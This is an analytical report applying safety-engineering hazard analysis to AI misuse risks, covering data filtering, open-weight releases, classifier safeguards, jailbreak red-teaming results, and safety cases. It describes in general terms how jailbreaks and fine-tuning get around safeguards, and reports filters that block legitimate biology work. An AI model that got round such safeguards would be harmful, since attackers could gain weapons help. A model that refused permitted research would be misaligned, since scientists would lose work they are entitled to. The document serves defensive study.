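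Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The researchers had an AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions from scientific abstracts, each meant to be easy for a non-expert who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstracts. A different protection, which disrupts how a model processes harmful material, stopped models from using the abstracts this way, but no protection withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for a text could also read it without the model, so the uplift may be small. That seems right for simple facts, but it is less convincing for a beginner who finds a technical paper and can't understand it, because the model may be able to explain it.

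Results from specialised biological models are less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins and largely preserved their performance on others. But fine-tuning on the removed virus families restored the lost performance, and this cost only about $80 in computing time even for the largest models. Filtering alone is therefore weak evidence of lasting safety if an attacker can obtain the missing data, though the result does not show that a filtered chatbot would be as easy to restore, because these models do not give written advice. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of this research, *Pretraining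 data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), some developers have nevertheless cited filtering to justify releasing weights.

Restoring lost abilities may also become easier. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, warns that AI agents may help users recreate capabilities that developers filtered out of biological tools. If so, weights that passed every test on release could later meet the description in W-1 without having changed. The developer could discover this by repeating the tests, but could not withdraw the copies.

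### Open-weight models in 2026

The verdict on gpt-oss dates from August 2025, and open-weight models have improved since then. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and UK AISI assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in June, averaged 11. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting these attacks.

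The two institutes published the assessment on 23 July. At the time, Moonshot AI planned to release the weights by 27 July. The tests covered only cyberattacks, so they do not establish whether W-1 holds for Kimi K3. CAISI also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, on problems that included advanced chemistry and biology. Skill at such problems is relevant to W-1 but differs from the ability to help a novice build a weapon.

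SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* provides evidence closer to the harm. SecureBio asked open and closed models about dangerous biological topics, and even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the questions. The low refusal rate matters for casual users, who may never try to alter a model. But a high rate would not have ruled out W-1, since a determined person with the weights could remove the refusals.

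SecureBio's estimate that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones is more informative for W-1. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a longer lag of eight months for that model, and Bengio and colleagues put the general gap at less than a year.

In July 2025 OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat its closed model ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry. If open-weight models were four to twelve months behind in these fields too, the best of them would have reached a similar level between November 2025 and July 2026. This estimate is rough, because the lag in biology may differ from the general one and OpenAI had not established that ChatGPT Agent met the High threshold. Even so, it means the reassuring result for gpt-oss cannot replace a test of a newer model.

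### Can safety belong to a model?

Safety engineers usually assess a system in the setting where people will use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and gives the example of a self-driving car on particular roads. Work on the most capable AI models is typically "upstream", because it takes place before anyone has settled on a particular use and examines what a model might do.

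Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University criticized the upstream approach in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024. They argue that, with few exceptions, a model cannot prevent misuse because it lacks the necessary context. For example, a phishing email may look like any other email but link to a malicious web page. A model that writes the email is not shown that page, so it could reliably avoid helping only by refusing to write any emails.

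They make a similar argument about biological weapons. They say that information on making pathogens is already online, and that the harder steps are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result. Most questions an attacker would ask concern ordinary biology, so a model guaranteed never to help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering work, which would cause L-2 on a large scale. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model.

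Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He thinks some safety measures belong at the model and others at the system or the setting where people use it. In his view, deciding between them takes care, and blanket statements that rule out either kind do not help.

For W-1, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against refusals, because a model has to judge each request without knowing who is asking or why. It is weaker against filtering, which aims to remove an ability and requires no judgement about the user. Filtering has a similar problem, though, since material useful to an attacker may also be useful to a vaccine researcher. O'Brien and colleagues found no damage to unrelated abilities, but that doesn't help a researcher whose work depends on the removed knowledge.

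Their claim about information is also dated. They named growing cells as one of the hard steps, and models have since outperformed most experts on a written test of troubleshooting virology procedures. That doesn't show that a novice could succeed in a laboratory, but help with troubleshooting goes beyond finding facts online.

On W-2, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that if the important defences are outside models, open and closed releases may not differ much in safety. This depends on which defences they mean. An open release leaves suppliers' checks on materials in place but lets an attacker avoid the developer's filters and account monitoring, which matter whenever the suppliers' checks fail. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge part of this by counting monitoring as a notable potential advantage of closed models.

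A hazard list for the weights only has to name dangerous states that the developer can prevent, and both W-1 and W-2 qualify. It doesn't have to establish that the weights are safe, which nobody can do without knowing the environment. This supports O'Keefe's position and gives a way to apply it. If a protection has to keep working after an attacker obtains a copy, the developer has to build it into the weights. Other protections can go where someone knows more about the user.

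## The hazard at the model with its safeguards

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can offer the model as a service. Customers send requests and get answers back, and the developer can check both on the way. With the boundary drawn around this service, the hazards describe what it does for the people who use it:

- **S-1:** the safeguarded model gives working help toward a weapon [L-1].
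- **S-2:** the developer serves a version or access route without the safeguards [L-1].
- **S-3:** the safeguarded model blocks legitimate medical, teaching or defensive work [L-2].

W-2 also stays on the list, because filters and monitoring do not apply to a stolen or published copy of the weights. S-3 is new and concerns L-2, which neither entry for the weights did. A safeguard that stops dangerous requests will also stop some harmless ones, just as TCAS created hazards of its own.

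### Capability as a precondition

When the system boundary included only the weights, capability was the whole hazard. With safeguards included, S-1 requires both a model that can give working help and safeguards that let that help through. Capability therefore moves from the list of hazards to the list of causes.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, published on 1 September. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology, while Mythos relaxes some of these for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, so W-1 holds for both. A hazard list for the weights would therefore be the same for Fable and Mythos, despite their different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing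 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, describes the same arrangement for the next version.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, bases two kinds of safety case on this distinction. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. If a model lacks a dangerous ability, the developer can argue from that alone that it is safe, whatever its safeguards. Once the model has the ability, the developer has to show that the safeguards work.

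### Serving the model without its safeguards

Vetted researchers need Mythos for work that Fable would block, so offering it reduces S-3. Read literally, S-2 then describes a state that the service needs to do its job, which is the same problem as listing "aircraft in flight" as a hazard. S-2 makes sense only if it means a version that lacks both the safeguards and equally strong controls in their place.

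Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets a similar test for trusted users. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections are for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make such weapons. Possible replacements for the filters include vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and incident response plans. An attacker might still pass the vetting or steal a trusted customer's access key, though Anthropic considers this unlikely.

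A developer can also cause S-2 by accident. If the output filter fails and the service keeps answering harmful requests, Anthropic considers this somewhat worse than a period in which a way around the filters is public. The service could return an error instead, but that would block legitimate work until the filter was running again. Faults in the surrounding software matter too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that a fault in an Anthropic test system sent people some text that the output filter had already flagged.

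### What each layer can see

The safeguards form four layers, and each works from different information.

| Layer | What it receives | What it decides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation | Whether and how to answer | Who is really asking, and why |
| Input filter | The request, before the model answers | Whether to pass it on, block it or send it to a weaker model | Danger that appears only in the answer |
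| Output filter | The answer, as the model writes it | Whether to stop the answer partway | Text already sent; answers that look harmless without the request |
| Account monitoring | Records of many conversations | Whether to warn, suspend, ban or report the user | Help that a user gets before the review |

Refusal training alone is weak against a determined person. Sharma and colleagues tested a model with and without filters, using jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) about chemical weapons. They had not used these jailbreaks to train the filters. The model refused 14% of the jailbreaks without the filters and over 95% with them.

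A model also can't check what a user tells it. In tests in September 2026, Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than its Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Those tests covered many kinds of harm besides weapons. Better training can help. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of jailbreaks in a set of tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but those tests concerned cyberattacks.

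The filters are separate models that the developer trains to recognise dangerous text. Anthropic writes rules describing permitted and forbidden content, has a language model generate examples of both, and trains the filters on those examples. Its first version used one filter for requests and another for answers. If an answer's meaning depends on the request, it can look harmless to a filter that reads only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the two filters with one that reads the answer together with the request.

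Account monitoring can use slower, more powerful models, because no customer is waiting for the result. It depends on records, and users of Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The results of monitoring can also change how the model itself behaves. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

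The layers support each other. Suppose the filters stop 95% of an attacker's attempts, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who needs 30 answers would make about 600 attempts, and the filters would block about 570 of them, which account monitoring could detect. But attempts are not independent, because an attacker may find a universal jailbreak, one method that works for most questions in a subject, and reuse it while triggering few blocks. Developers therefore concentrate their tests on universal jailbreaks.

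### One threshold, two hazards

A filter typically scores each exchange for how dangerous it looks, and the developer sets the threshold above which the service blocks it. Lowering the threshold makes S-1 less frequent and S-3 more frequent. The numbers below are invented for an example with 100 dangerous requests among a million legitimate ones.

| Threshold | Dangerous requests answered (S-1) | Legitimate requests blocked (S-3) |
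|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 200 |
| Medium | 5 | 2,000 |
| Low | 1 | 20,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium stops 15 more dangerous requests and blocks 1,800 more legitimate ones, or 120 for each dangerous request stopped. Lowering it from medium to low stops only four more dangerous requests and blocks another 18,000 legitimate ones, or 4,500 for each. At the low threshold, only about one blocked request in 200 is dangerous. Whether the low threshold is worthwhile depends on what an attacker could do with four more answers and on whose work the filter interrupts. Blocking a homework question does much less harm than blocking a question from a laboratory investigating an outbreak.

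Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model, rather than delay the general release by weeks or months (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The software engineer Addy Osmani listed some harmless requests that the filter caught, including a question about the model's favourite lobe-finned fish.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

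Retraining the filter, unlike changing its threshold, can improve the trade-off itself. In the invented example, a better filter might still let through only one dangerous request while blocking 3,000 legitimate ones instead of 20,000. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no rate. Outsiders can therefore see the improvement in S-3 but cannot tell whether S-1 became more likely.

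### How well the filters perform

Before releasing its ASL-3 filters in May 2025, Anthropic tested them on about 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. The filters blocked 99.7% of these, and everything from an internal trial about planning an attack. They blocked only 64.6% of one published biology test and 72.3% of another, but these rates are less worrying than they look because both tests leave out the most dangerous material.

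Automated tests like these rely on known methods, while human testers can invent new ones. In an earlier public challenge, people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the filters on the first question, four did so on all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. The filters that Anthropic later released were smaller than those in the challenge and were designed to produce fewer false refusals, so they may have been easier to beat.

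Sharma and colleagues also found that their filters raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues set out to reduce both increases and compared four designs. They counted a breach as serious if one method got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

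| Design | Testers' attempts | Serious breaches | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one for suspicious exchanges | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| A check on the model's internal activity, then a stronger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

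The last design needs little extra compute because its first check reuses calculations the model has already made. Only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to the stronger filter. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the design, and none found a method that made the model answer all eight questions at the required level of detail.

The saving in compute is clear, but the evidence for greater protection is weaker because it rests on a single breach. At the first design's rate, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 breaches in 198,000 attempts. If breaches occur at random, they would find one or none about 12% of the time even if the last design were no better. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and rewards partway through the series. Experts outside the paid testing programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with substantial effort and automated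 tools. Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI also attacked versions of the system, but the counts in the table cover only the paid programme.

The filters' false alarms mainly affect people who work on the subjects the filters cover. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% understates the effect on them, because most of a chatbot's traffic has nothing to do with biology. In 2025, Anthropic retrained its filters on variations of newly reported attacks, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. It also raised the share of false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

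An attacker who gets past the filters may still not get working help, because jailbreaks often make a model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues found that two jailbreaks reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 49% and 32%. They warn that attackers can probably find methods that reduce the model's competence less.

The hours experts spend finding a jailbreak show how hard it is to discover, but a novice can copy a published one. In 2025, Anthropic expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. It judged this acceptable because it assumed an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and because it could often repair the filters within one to ten days. If a single day of help were enough, an attacker might have to wait only a week or two for a working jailbreak.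 Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against attacks that need little guidance.

### A safety case for the safeguards

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could turn test results into an argument about risk. Their hypothetical developer claims that its safeguarded assistant does not raise expected harm above a threshold. Three further claims support this:

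1. The assistant can raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
2. The safeguards, and the developer's responses to new attacks, keep that risk below the threshold.
3. The safeguards stay in place and keep working for as long as the service runs.

Most of the work goes into supporting the second claim. Testers try to get answers to a representative set of dangerous requests, and the developer records how long they take. The developer does not ban the testers' accounts during this test. A separate team finds out how long a banned user would need to regain access, and the developer adds that time to the results.

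The developer then estimates how the delay affects attackers. The expected harm per year is:

*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the harm from a successful one, *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The assistant's uplift is *R* with the safeguarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant. In the model, safeguards change only *p(t)*, by making attackers take longer to get the same answers and so to reach the same chance of success. Clymer and colleagues' formula for the no-assistant case uses the success curve for an unsafeguarded assistant. This is apparently a misprint, since it would make every safeguarded assistant seem to reduce risk.

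Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers make ten attempts a year, and that half of the attackers give up after 30 days and half after 90. The safeguards double the time needed to get any given amount of help, so an attacker gets as much help in 90 days with the safeguarded assistant as in 45 days with an unsafeguarded one.

| | Chance of success after 30 days | After 90 days | Expected successes a year |
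|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.055 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 0.30 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 2% | 0.11 |

The safeguards cut the uplift by more than three-quarters, from 0.245 successes a year to 0.055, but expected successes are still twice what they would be with no assistant. Whether that is acceptable depends on the threshold, which has to be set separately.

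Testing continues after release, and the developer allows itself a month to correct any problem. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a complete failure of the safeguards, using example values, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month was fast enough. This argument depends on a delay between the hazard and the loss, which exists only because the attacker needs many answers. Clymer and colleagues accept that the argument would be hard to make for harms that take only a few requests.

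The case also needs several things to be true of the environment:

- The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.
- A successful attempt takes at least two weeks.
- The number of attempts is fixed, and a newly published jailbreak does not attract more.
- The assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their model's assumptions are false, but they think a developer can make them all conservative. The assumption about novices is becoming harder to defend. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For a model like that, the first claim may not hold, and a delay that discourages a novice might not discourage an organisation with paid staff.

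The estimates of *p(t)* and *D* also depend on assumptions about the environment. For example, if suppliers of materials became careless, *p(t)* would rise without any change to the service, and tests of the safeguards would not detect the increase.

### The residual-risk chain

Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for advanced AI, including the one by Clymer and colleagues, for concentrating on deployment and paying little attention to development. They want each measure to address the risk that earlier ones leave behind, and they sketch this for a model's weapons capability:

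1. The capability comes from relevant information in the training data. The developer cannot remove it completely because there is so much data.
2. The developer therefore trains the model on people's judgements of its answers, which makes it less likely to comply with harmful requests. This is imperfect.
3. To reduce the remaining risk, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.

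A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. Under UK safety regulation, risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop when a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. In the example, the owner may also accept that the training in step 2 makes the model more sycophantic (too ready to agree with users).

The chain records why each measure exists and who accepted the remaining risk. However, all three steps act on the weights, so it leaves out the filters and account monitoring, which a developer could add as steps 4 and 5. Step 1 is also abandoned rather early, since O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering the training data can take little compute and be at least partly effective.

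Feakins and colleagues give no figures for the chain and leave most of its assumptions about the environment unstated. Training can control the hazard only if attackers cannot retrain the weights and their requests resemble those the model has learned to refuse. The risk owner's decision also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and whether they could get the materials. Clymer and colleagues put the number of attempts and the chance of success into a formula, where a reviewer can challenge them. In the chain, the risk owner accounts for them only by judgement. The owner could record them in the hazard log that Feakins and colleagues recommend, which is a running list of hazards and the actions taken against each one.

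## The hazard at the deployed application

Many people use a model through another company's product. The model developer then receives requests from that company's account and may not know who typed them. Suppose a company rents a model and builds a chemistry study assistant on it. The assistant answers students' questions by combining the model with the company's own instructions, a library of textbooks and laboratory manuals, and tools such as a calculator and a literature search. A boundary around this product adds three hazards:

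- **A-1:** the application delivers working help toward a weapon to a user it has not vetted [L-1].
- **A-2:** the application combines model output with its own documents or tools into help that neither would give alone [L-1].
- **A-3:** the application keeps no record that would let anyone notice and stop such help [L-1].

A-1 corresponds to the state in the five-variable example where the safeguards fail for an anonymous user. A missing record harms nobody by itself, so A-3 is, strictly speaking, a failure to detect A-1 or A-2. It has its own entry because the builder must do different work to prevent it. S-3, blocking legitimate work, also stays on the list because the company's own instructions can make the assistant refuse too much.

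### What the builder adds and what it inherits

Five kinds of state are new at this boundary, and the builder sets them. It inherits three others along with the model.

| State | Set by | In the study assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Builder | Standing text that tells the model to help with coursework and decline other requests |
| Documents | Builder | Textbooks and laboratory manuals |
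| Tools | Builder | A calculator and a literature search |
| User population | Builder | Anyone with an email address, or only students at certain universities |
| Records | Builder | Which conversations the company keeps, for how long, and under whose name |
| Capability | Model developer | What the model can do in chemistry |
| Refusals and filters | Model developer | Which requests the service blocks or sends to a weaker model |
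| Model version | Model developer | Which model answers today, and when it changes |

The builder can rent a different model, but it usually can't adjust the filters or decide when the developer updates the model.

A-2 comes from the documents and tools. Suppose a student asks why a preparation keeps failing. The model gives a general explanation, which the developer's filters allow. A manual in the library supplies the exact conditions, and the calculator adapts them to the student's equipment. The product is meant to do this for coursework. On a more dangerous subject, the same combination could provide practical help, even though a test of the model alone would have found only the general explanation. The developer's filters may not catch it, because the application can display a page of the manual beside the answer without sending that page through the model. A library can also restore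 knowledge that the developer removed, as the abstracts did for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, conclude that nobody can assess a model's safety apart from the system around it, because prompts, retrieved documents, tools and workflows strongly affect its behaviour. They also note that a supplier may update a model outside the application owner's control. Unlike an aircraft maker, which freezes its software after certification, the builder of the study assistant may be unable to freeze the model it tested, so an update could cause A-1 even if the builder changes nothing.

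Inherited filters also affect L-2. Even after its August update, Anthropic's biology filter kept toxicology questions away from Fable 5. The company illustrates how closely medicine and poison can overlap with captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A pharmacology student might reasonably ask the study assistant how they did this, and the developer's filter would determine which model answered.

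The builder's records matter because the developer designed its account monitoring around its own customers. If 50,000 students use the assistant through one company account, the developer receives one stream of chemistry questions, many of them about toxic or reactive substances. Unless the builder labels each request with a user ID, the developer may not notice that one person has asked a worrying series of questions. Suspending the account would stop that person, but it would also cut off every other student. The builder can suspend only that student if its records link the conversations to a person.

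A series of requests can reveal more than any one of them. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons work. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reported that they had bypassed geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work. Anthropic did not know whether the scientists were trying to develop a pathogen. If they had used the study assistant, their questions would have reached the developer mixed with other users' questions.

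Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a new system that gives business customers more of this work. They store their data in cloud infrastructure they control and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data. Both options protect privacy, but they would make A-3 depend heavily on the builder, because if the study assistant's company did not review the alerts, perhaps nobody would.

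### The same model in two products

McDermid and colleagues use a humanoid robot to show why safety depends on context. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, it mainly endangers maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable its autonomy before they start work.

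The chemistry assistant could also have two versions. Anyone with an email address can join the open app, while a laboratory that develops antidotes uses a version restricted to staff it has vetted. Suppose a user of each version asks the same detailed question about a toxic compound. Let *p* be the chance that the person asking plans an attack, *H* the harm that the answer would then cause, and *V* its value to a legitimate user. Answering is worthwhile if:

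*pH < (1 − p)V*

The figures below are invented, and *H* and *V* use the same arbitrary units.

| | Open study app | Vetted laboratory tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user plans an attack, *p* | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Harm from helping an attacker, *H* | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Value to a legitimate user, *V* | 1 | 50 |
| Expected harm, *pH* | 10 | 1 |
| Expected value, *(1 − p)V* | About 1 | About 50 |
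| Better response | Refuse | Answer |

Vetting reduces the expected harm by a factor of ten. The value of an answer differs by more than that between the two products, because an answer that satisfies a student's curiosity might save a researcher weeks of work. Using the same filter threshold for both would therefore either block the laboratory's work or allow too many answers in the open app.

The laboratory is not safer in every respect, because an employee who plans an attack may already have the skills and equipment that a novice lacks. If that made the harm 50 times as large, expected harm and expected value in the laboratory would be about equal. A-1 as worded also leaves out this employee, whom the laboratory has vetted. The laboratory could broaden the entry to cover help for any purpose it has not approved, but it would still need records to discover when an employee's purpose had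 changed.

A-2 may also be worse in the laboratory. The assistant's documents there could include unpublished results, and its tools might include real instruments. Anthropic has previewed a standard that allows Claude to operate laboratory equipment directly. An assistant with that connection could carry out some steps itself, so an analyst would need to consider its actions as well as its answers.

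### The safety element out of context

A model developer can't make this comparison for every product, because many don't exist yet when it tests the model. Suppliers of car parts have a similar problem. ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, allows a supplier to analyse a part as a "safety element out of context", before anyone has settled on a particular use. The supplier states its assumptions about how carmakers will use the part and bases its analysis on them. A carmaker that buys the part has to confirm that those assumptions hold in its own vehicle. If they don't, it has to change the design or have the part analysed again.

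McDermid and colleagues find it difficult in practice to analyse a component's hazards without knowing the system it will be used in. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A car might have one motor at each wheel, one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or just one or two motors driving the rear wheels. The same fault can have different effects in these layouts. If a motor driving a single wheel stops, the car could pull to one side, while losing a motor that drives a whole axle would affect both wheels. A supplier that doesn't know the layout has to analyse all of them, which is harder than analysing one actual design.

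A general-purpose model has far more possible uses. If each of the five kinds of state that a builder sets had only ten possible values, there would be 100,000 products to analyse. The developer has to narrow the analysis with assumptions, which each builder can then check.

| The developer would assume | The study assistant's builder would confirm |
|---|---|
| The builder can keep a banned user out | Registering again requires more than a new email address |
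| The documents do not supply what the safeguards withhold | A chemist has reviewed the library and tested answers that draw on it |
| The safeguards cover everything the user receives | No tool result or document page reaches a student unchecked |
| Only approved people use a version with fewer safeguards | The open app uses the ordinary version of the model |
| Someone can trace dangerous help to a user and respond in time | The company keeps records for each student, and a named employee reviews alerts |
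| The test results apply to the version in use | The company repeats its tests after each update |

A mismatch can easily arise in the assumption about banned users. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues counts the time a banned user needs to regain access as part of the attacker's delay. If the study assistant lets a banned student register again within a minute, much of that delay disappears, but the developer's own tests still give the same result.

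The builder also makes assumptions about the developer, such as how often its filters fail and whether it will announce updates. Upstream tests don't give the builder all the information it needs. McDermid and colleagues contrast evaluations in which tens of percent of jailbreaks succeed with conventional safety targets of perhaps one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours. They say that whether those jailbreak rates are acceptable depends on the context of use, which upstream frameworks largely omit.

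They suggest that upstream tests could instead list general ways models go wrong, for downstream engineers to interpret. One entry might be that a model performs worse on unfamiliar material. An engineer working on a self-driving car would ask whether French and German road signs differ enough to matter. The study assistant's builder would ask whether filters trained on ordinary conversation still work on exam questions and pages from laboratory manuals.

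McDermid and colleagues also sketch a safety case with separate modules for the general-purpose model, its adaptation to a purpose, the wider system and the ethics of using it. They put retrieved documents in the module on adaptation, so the builder of the study assistant would have to argue that its library is safe. They warn that two systems built on the same model may share its limitations. If the builder relied on a second copy of the model to check every answer, that copy could miss the same dangerous answers as the first.

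Engineers who build applications on a closed model have to make these arguments without seeing much of how it was developed. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, address engineers in this position, whose products include clinical chat assistants and systems that explain a self-driving car's decisions. They find that the model's development can be too complex for established, context-specific methods to handle.

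### How analysts have drawn this boundary

*From Silos to Systems* includes a case study of text-to-image models that artists use to make storyboards, the sketches that plan a video. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon conducted eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. People who worked with the models reported little control over how the models behaved in use, and the possible uses were open-ended. The analysts found that a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone inside it could control a given hazard.

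They therefore drew the boundary around making and distributing one specific output, such as a storyboard. Within that boundary, people can control the spread of false or harmful content through the prompts they enter, the filters they apply and the decision to publish.

For the study assistant, the equivalent boundary would enclose one answer, along with the question, instructions, documents and tool results that went into it. This helps the analyst find A-2, because everything the application combined can be inspected. It works less well for the other two hazards. An artist can decide not to publish a finished storyboard, but a student has the help as soon as the answer appears. A-3 also concerns a series of answers, perhaps over several weeks, so the builder needs a boundary wide enough to include each user's history.

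*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed example. RobotCorp is a fictional company whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories. It wants to use a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots.

RobotCorp's boundary contains the model as the company has configured it, the surrounding software and the agent's permissions. It also contains checks on the code, protections in the robots in case harmful code gets through, and monitoring of the company's other systems. The Gemini agent as Google supplies it is outside the boundary, in the environment, along with the internet and the regulators. The same model appears on both sides of the boundary because RobotCorp takes responsibility for how the agent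 behaves with these permissions and checks, but makes no claim about the model in anyone else's product.

The safety claim covers three months. If RobotCorp moves from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6, it has to validate the new configuration before the agent can add code to the product again. The study assistant's builder could adopt the same rule, but only if it knows when the model has changed and can take the assistant offline or keep the old version running during the tests.

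A builder who leaves the supplied model outside the boundary still can't assume that it is safe. The builder needs either evidence from the developer or controls that work when the model misbehaves. Barrett and colleagues looked for such evidence in Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming (an AI secretly pursuing its own goals) and found it of limited use to RobotCorp. The case covered deployment inside Google and relied on Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. It addressed severe harm, which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. Some objections to the case were also unresolved.

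The team could not justify RobotCorp's original plan to deploy the agent. It added controls and changed the decision from deploying the agent to investing in further controls and evidence. The exercise lasted 12 weeks and used role play, so it tests a way of reasoning about the boundary but provides no evidence that the controls would work.

When the team compared its case with guidance on insider threats, it found an omission relevant to dangerous technical assistance. It had not considered whether the AI might improve a malicious employee's skills. The analysis had started with harm by the agent itself, but the agent could contribute to this harm just by answering the employee's questions. A company with robots in biology laboratories would need to add this hazard.

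Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply safety evidence with their models, as makers of other safety-critical parts do. This evidence would include the conditions under which the developer's claims hold, the known ways the model can fail, and test results for an identified version of the model. They say developers do not currently give customers safety cases of this kind.

### Access that depends on the user

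Access terms already put some conditions on customers. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations the company's main models for legitimate biological work. Applicants must verify their identity and have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. They may use the access only for approved activities, which can include vaccine development, public health work and science education under an institution's supervision.

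The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders, and a named person who oversees access. Customers must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and most customers must pay OpenAI's costs if their misuse leads to a third-party claim.

These terms partly serve the same purpose as the assumptions that a parts supplier states. But a customer can report only the misuse it notices. If it keeps no useful records, it may have nothing to report within the 24 hours, and OpenAI could wrongly conclude that no misuse occurred.

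Other schemes differ in what they change for an approved user. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* covers selected institutions. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports similar restrictions on GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model. Anthropic has one scheme for life scientists and another for computer security, and its *Cyber Verification Program* gives the terms of the second.

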